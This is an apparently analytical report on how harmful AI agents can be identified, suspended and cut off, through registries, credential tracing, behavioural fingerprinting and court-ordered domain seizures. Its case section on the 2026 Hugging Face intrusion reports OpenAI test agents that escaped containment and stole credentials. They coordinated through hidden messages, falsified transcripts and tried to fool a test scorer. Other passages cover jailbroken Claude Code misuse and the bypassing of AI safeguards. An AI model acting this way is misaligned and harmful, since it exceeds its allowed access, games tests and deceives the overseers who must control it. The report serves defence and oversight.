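A company often controls its agents, its sign-in system and its computers, so it can refuse any agent without an approved identity. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, for example, searches a company's computers for agents and shuts down those that the security team has not approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). An agent may still use an employee's login. In an example from PYMNTS, an agent pays a supplier twice, which registers in security software as an authorised user doing normal work. The company also controls only its own systems. If the importer's stock agent has an API key for a supplier's shop, disabling the agent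 in Entra leaves that key working.

A marketplace can make registration a condition of trading. Suspending an agent then cuts it off from every seller there, though it may still trade elsewhere. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect platforms to want this protection against people who create many false accounts. They cite a US fraud case in which someone generated music with AI and used fake Spotify accounts to stream it, costing the company millions of dollars.

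Registration achieves little if anyone can repeat it anonymously. South criticises an early design of the Model Context Protocol for this reason, because it let any program register with a server and receive credentials without any link to a real person or company. Suppose an operator obtains a new identity after each suspension. If the marketplace takes d hours to suspend each identity and the operator needs r hours to get another, the agent is active for this share of the time:

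active share = d / (d + r)

If each suspension takes six hours, the result depends heavily on how hard it is to register again:

| Time to get a new identity | Share of time the agent is active |
|---|---|
| One minute | 99.7% |
| One day | 20% |
| Three days | 8% |

These figures assume that the operator has no spare identities. An operator who registered 100 in advance could switch to the next one immediately, so the marketplace also needs to limit how many identities each person or company can have.

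Most sites on the open web serve visitors without identifying them. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the internet's standards body, lets an agent's software sign its requests so that a website can check where they came from. It identifies the company that provides the agent rather than the individual agent, so a site that relies on it alone would have to block all of that company's agents to stop one. A suspended agent could also leave out the signature and use an ordinary browser. South notes that websites can hardly distinguish such an agent from its user.

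Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that websites could give unsigned visitors slower or more limited access. This would reduce the damage from unidentified agents but also inconvenience people. A site that already requires a verified account for payments or bulk messages can demand an agent identity more easily than a site anyone can read. For an agent that has never registered, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing the owner through the company that supplies the agent.

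In Case A, the importer can suspend its own agent but still has to cancel any credentials the agent holds at shops that don't check its identity. In Case B, the criminal will either avoid services that require registration or register with somebody else's documents. In Case C, the agent can't register where a living person or existing company must answer for it, so services with that rule can refuse it before it does any harm.

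### Privacy, small developers and borrowed identities

An identity that many services recognise could also help them track the agent's user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites, and warn that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an agent. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials, which let an agent disclose only the facts a service needs. For example, an agent might prove that a registered company is responsible for it without naming the company. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it when someone has a legitimate claim.

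Both methods can make it harder to link separate harms to one agent. If an agent gives every shop a different pseudonym, the shops can't tell that their complaints concern the same agent. The issuer could still suspend all the pseudonyms together if it kept a private list of them and the shops sent it their complaints. But that list would be valuable to thieves and governments.

Compulsory IDs could also shut out people who run agents on their own computers. They might have to move to a large provider just to get an identity. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites need for secure connections, as a model for an agent service. This would keep registration cheap, but a certificate that proves only control of a website or key doesn't identify a responsible person, and a suspended operator could get a new one within minutes.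 A better compromise is to require stronger checks only for risky activities. Chan, Kolt and colleagues oppose a universal requirement and suggest requirements for large financial transactions and services that contact people, such as telephone calls.

False identities are partly a technical problem. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one or attach a genuine ID to another agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures make the first two much harder, but preventing the third requires a reliable link between the ID and the agent's output. These measures don't stop a person from lending a genuine identity to someone else. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think the risk to the lender's reputation would discourage this, but that risk doesn't deter a criminal who has stolen the identity or paid a desperate person for it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also warn against treating an ID as conclusive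 evidence, since investigators could blame the person whose identity was stolen.

### Who controls the registries

If a few companies issued most agent identities, they could decide which agents may do business. They might favour their own products or suspend agents under political pressure. Microsoft's records already include a field that shows whether Microsoft itself has disabled a blueprint.

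A registrar can also be too lenient. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Edelman found in 2009 that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan, Wei and colleagues recommend outside oversight of certifiers and public information about their checks.

Competition between registrars would reduce any one company's power, but South warns that an agent might then need dozens of incompatible identities. A suspended agent might also move to another registrar. South suggests federation, in which registrars keep separate records but recognise each other's identities. To stop suspended agents from switching registrars, they would also have to share suspensions promptly and agree on when to honour them. Honouring every suspension automatically could let one registrar's mistake shut an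 agent out everywhere, but having each registrar investigate first would give a harmful agent more time to act.

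## Linking accounts and credentials to a particular agent

A registry can suspend a harmful agent only after someone has identified it. The first evidence is usually an account or credential, such as the address that sent a phishing email or the key used to delete a customer's files. An investigator then has to establish which account was used, which program used it, which model chose the program's actions, and who is responsible. The investigator can get one of these right and the next one wrong. For instance, a bank may know exactly which account received stolen money but still blame an account holder who was tricked into letting someone else use the account.

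### Account, program, model and responsible person

| Question | Main evidence | Who usually has it | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account acted? | Service logs, key identifiers | The service | Stolen credentials |
| Which program used it? | OAuth records, device and network traces | The service, or a cloud company | Shared keys, relays |
| Which model chose the actions? | Records of requests to the model | The model provider, or the operator | Downloaded models, several models in one agent |
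| Who is responsible? | Payment records, identity checks, wallet clusters | Banks, cloud companies, exchanges | Stolen cards, borrowed names, mixers |

A service normally logs each request's time, account, network address and key identifier (a short label that tells keys apart without revealing the secret). These records are enough to block the account or the key.

Identifying the program takes more work because it can give a false name, but other traces are harder to fake. An authorisation server issues each OAuth token to a registered app, so its records show which app received the token. Software libraries also differ in how they open an encrypted connection, so a service may detect that a supposed web browser is a script. But if the requests come through a relay, the service may see the relay's network address and connection details instead of the program's.

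Shared keys make it hard to identify which agent acted, even when nobody is trying to hide it. If the importer's stock agent and billing agent use the same API key at a supplier's shop and one of them cancels every open order, the shop can't tell from its log which one did it. Giving each agent its own key would avoid this.

The shop is even less likely to know which model was involved, because it receives only the finished request. A model provider can compare its records with the shop's log to see whether the times and contents match. If the operator runs a downloaded model, no outside company has such records. An agent may also plan with one model and write its messages with another.

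To find the person responsible, investigators often follow the payments for the agent's server or model use. If the payments were made in crypto-assets, they can try wallet clustering, which groups addresses that seem to have the same owner. One bitcoin payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and spending from each address requires its own signature, so investigators assume that one person controls them all. If any address in the cluster has sent coins to or received coins from an exchange that checks identities, the exchange may be able to name a customer. The assumption fails for CoinJoin payments, in which strangers deliberately combine their coins in one transaction. Even a correct cluster shows only that the same keyholder controls the addresses, and the keyholder could be a program.

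### How Hugging Face shut out an unknown attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It was one of several incidents that year in which models under test entered real companies' systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

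The agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face recorded their last action about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the company's security team had cut the agents' network access by then. Several of Hugging Face's security systems had produced warnings over the weekend, but nobody had connected them. SANS, a security-training organisation, notes that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation.

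Hugging Face also revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. It still didn't know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company wrongly suggested that this might be either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted downloadable one.

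| Question | What Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The intruder had taken several credentials belonging to its services | The agents had also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials |
| Program | An agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool | About 700 agents taking OpenAI's test |
| Model | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
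| Responsible operator | Unknown | OpenAI |

The cut on 13 July was only part of the reason the attack ended, because activity was already falling. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety lab Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish.

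Hugging Face had to do a lot of work to identify which credentials to revoke. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, then matched these with its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to the summary reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the agents' disguised messages. Relying on that search could have left many stolen credentials working.

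The company had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken. SANS adds that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malware, so investigators had to separate real damage from misleading traces.

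### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service that supplied software packages, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Revoking the credentials closed one route to the internet, but after OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, the agents found another and were back online just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

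| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects unusual activity in its research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace some exposed credentials, and the companies discover the connection |
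| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were involved |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found an account at another company where the agents had been storing files. Some of those files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two during its own incident response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

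Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software-package service. Any one of these clues could have misled the investigators. Thieves trade stolen credentials, for example, and an intruder might have been using OpenAI's service as a relay. All three together would be much harder to explain without a common source.

The published dates differ in a few places:

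- Willison's timeline puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI's later report gives 17 July and explains the reason for the contact, so that date is more reliable.
- Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July and OpenAI dates it to 8 July. Hugging Face starts with the first action it recovered, while OpenAI starts when its agents reached the internet. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July.
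- Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 29 July for Hugging Face's technical account. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) carries the date 27 July.

### Shutting an agent out and stopping it at the source

Hugging Face could protect itself without identifying OpenAI because it controlled the servers and credentials that the agents were using. It had no control over OpenAI's computers, where ExploitGym tests were still running six days later. To stop an agent where it is running, somebody has to find its operator or hosting company.

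The delay harmed OpenAI itself. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. They also created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted about eight hours later. Some of the agents that day ran on a different unreleased model and used a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have stopped them.

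OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. If the agents had left its internal systems alone on 19 July, the tests might have continued for much longer. Finding the connection also depended on two companies comparing evidence openly, and the criminal in Case B would not share evidence. OpenAI says a monitoring system it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement in hindsight, and staff would still have had to act on the alert, whereas on 27 June they did not act on one. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company and to end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

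### Which of the 1,200 agents did it

Even after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, it was hard to tell what each agent had done. According to Willison, the agents left messages for each other through a part of the software-package service that required no sign-in, so no credential showed which agent had written each message. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

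The agents chose their own names on the board, often based on their assigned task. One called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task took a similar name and came to coordinate much of the group's work. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They took a random sample of 30 agents and traced work that nine of them had received back to this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. No credential recorded these relationships, so a system that relied on formal delegation chains would have missed them.

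Some of the records were also false. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts in the review contained such substitutions, though all the ones the reviewers saw were small. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access, but they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. Few victims could afford an investigation like that, so it is usually more practical to stop a whole group of agents than to identify which ones caused the harm.

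Hugging Face did not have the agents' written reasoning, and inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning, and found from it that the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Stolen credentials also implicated innocent account holders. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. In a later update to a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. The models used one account as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the other two. A service that checked only its own account records would have blamed its customer.

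Finding the operator doesn't settle the legal question. Schneier asks why the US government is not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, which suggests that blaming the wrong operator could be dangerous.

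### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In a case of deliberate misuse in mid-September 2025, the model provider, Anthropic, detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

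Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. It didn't publish the time of each ban, so ten days is roughly the longest that any of the accounts it found could have stayed active after the first detection. That is a long time when an agent can attack several targets at once. But the investigators had to find the linked accounts, and banning the first one could have warned the operators to move to others.

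Unlike Hugging Face, Anthropic knew which model was involved and which accounts were using it, and it could read the operators' instructions. The people behind the accounts were harder to identify. When Anthropic made the campaign public in November 2025, it said with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it released little technical evidence that outsiders could check. Anthropic didn't need that conclusion to ban the accounts. The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts, but it could still open new ones or switch to a downloadable model.

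### Recognising agents from their behaviour

When a service has no reliable identity to check, it can look for patterns in what a visitor writes or does. This has worked well in tests with a fixed list of candidates. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built LLMmap, a tool that sends a chat program a few chosen questions and compares the answers with known examples. With eight questions, it picked the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

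In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences between models remained even after another model rewrote or translated the text.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal an agent, because the size and timing of its messages depend on which tools it uses. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported an F1 score of about 0.87 for recognising agents this way, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines missed agents and false matches into one number, so it doesn't show the false-positive rate, which a service would need to know before blocking anyone.

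These results are hard to apply in an emergency. A program that must choose from a list will pick the wrong name if the real model isn't on the list, and the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been released. Recognising a model also does not show which of its users is causing the harm. Meta's Muse, for example, has millions of users, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A determined operator can also change the agent's instructions, slow it down or send its messages through a second model.

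Harmful agents are usually a tiny share of all accounts, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to harmful agents. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 100 | 95 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

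Blocking every flagged account would shut out 9,999 innocent customers to stop 95 harmful agents, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would be harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one innocent account in 10,500.

A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. If it has the same error rates, about 90 harmful agents and 100 innocent accounts would fail both checks, and one staff member could review those 190 accounts in a few days. But the mistakes often overlap. A harmless shopping agent that works quickly through the night might fail checks on timing and writing style for the same reason. The service could ask flagged customers to sign in again before it blocks anyone, though an agent that has the customer's password might pass.

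Decoy credentials produce far fewer false alarms. A company can leave a fake key where an intruder would look for one, and no customer has a legitimate reason to use it, though an employee or a security scanner may occasionally set it off by accident. SANS recommends using decoys widely because agents can't easily tell them from real credentials. When an intruder uses the fake key, the company learns which connection to block and which machine the intruder has probably searched, but not who is running the agent.

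## Court-ordered seizure of domains and servers

A victim who has found the servers behind an attack, but not the person running them, can still go to court. American judges accept lawsuits against unidentified defendants, called "John Does", and can order other companies to take away the web addresses and servers those defendants use. A judge may sign the order within a day of the request. But the operator usually still has the software and can rent another server, so the harm often resumes within days or weeks.

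### What a court can take away

A domain name, such as example.com, stands in for the numerical address of a server. A company called a registry keeps the master list of names with a given ending, such as .com, and retailers called registrars sell the names to customers. A registry or a registrar can point a name at a different server.

Many seizures target botnets, which are groups of infected computers under one operator's control. Each infected computer regularly contacts a command-and-control server for instructions. If investigators take over the domain name that the computers use to find that server, they can redirect the traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole. The computers then stop receiving the operator's instructions, and the sinkhole's records help investigators find and warn the computers' owners.

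| What the court takes | Who carries out the order | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Registry or registrar | The server still runs, and programs that know its numerical address can reach it |
| Server | Hosting company, or police who collect the machine | Copies on other servers |
| Hosting account | Hosting company | Servers the operator rents elsewhere |
| Control traffic | Whoever runs the sinkhole, or network companies that block the traffic | Harmful software on the infected computers, and orders they have already received |

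Authorities sometimes clean the infected machines too. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* that federal authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related US domains. They blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

### A civil case from complaint to injunction

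Microsoft has filed around 40 lawsuits of this kind since 2008. In June 2026 it went after Amadey, malware that gives criminals access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. The court filings listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) give the dates:

1. On 10 June, Microsoft filed a complaint against John Does 1–5 in a federal court in Miami. It asked the judge to keep the case secret so that the defendants would not move their servers.
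2. On 11 June, the judge sealed the case and issued a temporary restraining order without hearing from the defendants. The judge also let Microsoft demand information from other companies early and notify the defendants electronically.
3. Microsoft could then send the order to the registries and registrars, so that they would transfer the domains to it or disable them.
4. On 24 June, the case became public. Microsoft posted the papers online, which gave the defendants formal notice and 21 days to respond.
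5. On 25 June, the court modified the restraining order at Microsoft's request.
6. On 7 July, the court issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

The judge took one day to issue the first order. An earlier Microsoft case against a phishing scheme moved just as fast. The company filed on 30 June 2020, and a judge gave registries five business days from 1 July to act, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*. These dates don't include the investigation before the complaint, which may take weeks or months.

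The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) shows what such an order requires. Google had sued the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The judge found that Google would suffer harm that money could not repair, that it was likely to win, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public. Google also had to deposit a $75,000 bond, which can compensate the defendants if they were wrongly restrained.

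The order gave registries three business days to move the domains to a registrar of Google's choice, or five if the existing registrar did not help. The court asked hosting companies to use their best efforts to block the botnet's traffic, disable its servers and suspend its accounts. They had to preserve the data, give Google any records that identified the customers, and say nothing to those customers until they had carried out the order. If a listed domain also carried someone else's content, the host was to move that content to a new domain and tell the content's owner.

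### A criminal seizure warrant

Police and prosecutors instead seek a seizure warrant. An investigator swears an affidavit, and a judge issues the warrant after finding probable cause that the property is subject to forfeiture. The owner may not learn of the warrant until the website changes.

For example, the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture* (2024) authorized officers to seize two domains as part of an international operation called Magnus. A judge in Austin signed it on 24 October 2024, and officers had until 7 November to carry it out. The warrant required the registrar, Namecheap, to point the domains at FBI servers, lock them against further changes and spread the new settings "as quickly as practicable". The government would then display a seizure notice on both sites.

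The 2025 case against Lumma Stealer shows how quickly operators can replace seized domains. Lumma's developers rented the malware to criminals, who used it to steal passwords, bank details and crypto wallets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation*, on 19 May the government seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. The administrators told customers about three replacement domains the next day, and the government seized those on 21 May.

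### Two seizures aimed at abuse of AI

The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to AI services. Its members collected keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed, used them to get into those customers' accounts, and bypassed the services' safeguards. The people who bought access then generated sexual images, including some of celebrities. Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024, and the seizure of the group's website became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

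CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to a sinkhole and got court permission to collect evidence from the companies hosting the group's systems. By February it had identified four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that some suspected members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft cites this reaction as proof of deterrence but gives no figures for how much abuse continued.

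Seizing the website did not cancel the stolen keys. The AI companies had to revoke them, which they could do without a court order. In an amended complaint, Microsoft alleged that one defendant had a version of the group's tools that worked with Google's cloud and apparently stolen Google keys. The code was in a public repository, so anyone with a working key and a server could presumably set up another copy.

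EvilTokens came closer to an AI agent, although people still ran it. Criminals paid $1,500 to join and $500 for each subscription period. The service stole session tokens, the credentials that keep a user signed in, and an AI chatbot then searched each victim's mailbox for payments to divert and people to impersonate. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that the service launched in February 2026 and compromised more than 12,000 inboxes. Acting on a court order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 other domains on 15 September. London police arrested two men three days later and released them on bail.

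The service had operated for about seven months by then. Taking its websites offline cut about 1,000 criminals off from their tools but did not cancel the session tokens they had already copied, so Microsoft and its partners also had to identify and warn the victims.

### How Lumma recovered

The Lumma operation was much larger. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) says the company filed its civil case on 13 May 2025 and seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, in addition to the five the government seized. Microsoft redirected more than 1,300 domains to its sinkholes. In the previous two months, Lumma had infected over 394,000 Windows computers.

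The Lumma malware was soon back. The security company Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level over June and July. SC Media explains that the authorities had failed to seize Lumma's central server, so its operators could restore the service quickly. The operators also moved some of the service to Selectel, a Russian hosting company.

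Exposing Lumma's alleged core members did more damage than seizing its domains. After somebody published their identities later in 2025, Trend Micro recorded a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many of Lumma's customers moved to two competitors, Vidar and StealC. Lumma's activity rose again in the week of 20 October. Trend Micro's figures come only from its own customers, so they may not match the worldwide trend, but they suggest that Lumma depended more on its customers' trust than on its domains.

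Microsoft's June 2026 case targeted StealC itself. European police were already investigating it under Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign against the infrastructure that criminals use to spread malware. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that the joint action disrupted more than 200 control servers and freed over 18,000 computers from the criminals' control. In the first two weeks of May, investigators had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show how many infected computers the operation missed.

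### What happened after police seized attack-for-hire sites

The best evidence on the lasting effects of seizures comes from "booters", websites that carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a fee. These attacks flood a target with traffic until real visitors can't get through. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month.

In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter quickly reopened under a new domain.

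*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a bigger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in the first. The researchers redirected the seized domains to their own page to count visitors, and checked weekly whether each booter had returned.

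| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that returned | 25 of 48 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |

The booters that returned after the first wave lost customers, and their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized ones had. But attacks fell only briefly.

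To measure the attacks, Vu and colleagues used records from two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the network-security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that booters advertise on their own sites. They built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimated how far the real number fell below that. If b is the model's coefficient for the first wave, the estimated fall is 1 − e^b. For the decoy network Hopscotch, b was −0.499, so the fall was about 39%. Applying the same formula to the other coefficients gives:

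| Data | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters commonly use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, but the estimates are rough. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant drop the year before, when there was no seizure. The true effect of the seizures may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

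Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had no significant effect in any of the data. This was partly because the two booters that reported the most attacks, together more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. New booters also opened, and customers knew of alternatives, since about a quarter of visitors to the seized domains tried more than one of those domains.

The two waves were 142 days apart. If police seized a second-wave site's domain every 142 days and the site returned after 42 hours each time, it would be offline only 1.2% of the time. To keep the site offline half the time, police would have to seize each new domain within 42 hours of the site's return.

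Seizures may still discourage people. Some operators left the market after the first wave, and fewer forum users described the attacks as legal. An earlier British campaign used Google adverts to warn that DDoS attacks are illegal. It coincided with six months of flat demand for attacks on UK targets, while attacks on other countries kept rising. Such warnings could deter people from running a harmful agent, but they would not stop one that was already running.

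### Foreign registries and replacement domains

A US court has direct power over American registries and hosting companies. The registry for .com is American, so a US court can take a .com name even if a foreign customer bought it from a foreign registrar. The court can't force a registry in Russia or China to hand over a .ru or .cn name, so the plaintiff needs help from police or courts in that country.

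Booter operators may have learned this, since a smaller share of the domains seized in the second wave were registered in the United States, though that wave included only 13 domains. Microsoft (2025) complains that criminals exploit gaps between countries' laws. It had just used a New York court order to seize 338 websites of RaccoonO365, a phishing service whose customers had stolen at least 5,000 Microsoft passwords. Microsoft identified the service's leader in Nigeria but had to refer the case to police abroad, and it expected the group to try to rebuild. Arrests in Nigeria followed in December, three months after Microsoft announced the seizure.

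Criminals can also prepare replacement domains in advance. Some booter operators keep a stock of unused names. Some malware contains a formula that generates a long list of possible domains, so the operator needs to register only one to regain control. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes how the company's investigators worked out the Necurs botnet's formula in 2020 and blocked more than six million future names. Blocking names in advance wouldn't work against an agent that chose each name itself and sent it to its copies in an ordinary message.

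Adding new domains to an existing order is quicker than starting another lawsuit. In the BadBox case, Google has to ask the judge to approve each addition. In some of Microsoft's cases, the court instead appoints a monitor who can deal with new domains as they appear. The monitor in a case against a Chinese espionage group served from 2021 until June 2025.

But even a quick procedure applies to only one group at a time. On 14 October 2026, a month after the EvilTokens order, Microsoft announced another order against three other phishing platforms. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* that the three platforms had sent more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January.

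### Agents with no controlling server

Seizing a botnet's control server stops the infected computers from receiving new orders. An AI agent gets its next step from a model, so it could keep working after a court seizes its operator's website. The nearest equivalent to the control server is the model provider, but an agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine has no separate server to seize.

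An operator who does want to send new instructions can use an ordinary email account, chat channel or shared document. A court wouldn't seize a major email provider's domain to stop one customer. It would have to order the provider to close a particular account, which the plaintiff would first need to find. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages through OpenAI's own software-package service, which an outside investigator would have had little reason to suspect. Booters used the messaging app Telegram to tell customers about new domains after a seizure.

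Blockchains are even harder to shut down. In 2021 Google sued the operators of Glupteba, a botnet that could look up the address of a new control server in bitcoin transactions. No court can delete those transactions, so investigators had to keep disabling the servers.

### When a seizure would stop the three agents

The importer in Case A can shut down its agent's server in minutes without a court order. A seizure would matter only if the importer refused to act or had gone out of business. A court could then order the cloud company to switch off the server, which would stop the agent unless it had a copy elsewhere. Seizing the importer's domain would be a poor alternative, because staff would lose their company email while the agent could still place orders in suppliers' shops.

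A domain seizure works against the criminal in Case B if the agent depends on a phishing site to collect passwords, but it may come late. Suppose a victim files a complaint on Monday morning, the judge signs the order on Tuesday, and the registry takes its full three business days and acts on Friday morning. An agent stealing $2,000 an hour would take $192,000 in those four days, and the criminal could have a new site running the day after the seizure.

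A court can do more against Case B by targeting businesses that supply many criminals at once. In January 2026, Microsoft and police forces in several countries took down RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual desktops for fraud. Microsoft links RedVDS to about $70 million of reported losses in the United States since March 2025. An earlier action targeted Storm-1152, which had created around 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft says that action cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. Finding a new supplier of servers or accounts takes a criminal longer than buying a new domain.

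The agent in Case C doesn't need a website, so investigators would have to find the machine it runs on. If it runs on only one machine and the hosting company obeys a court order to switch that machine off, the agent stops. If the wallet key exists only in sealed hardware on that machine, the coins can't move while the machine is off, but the court can't collect them either.

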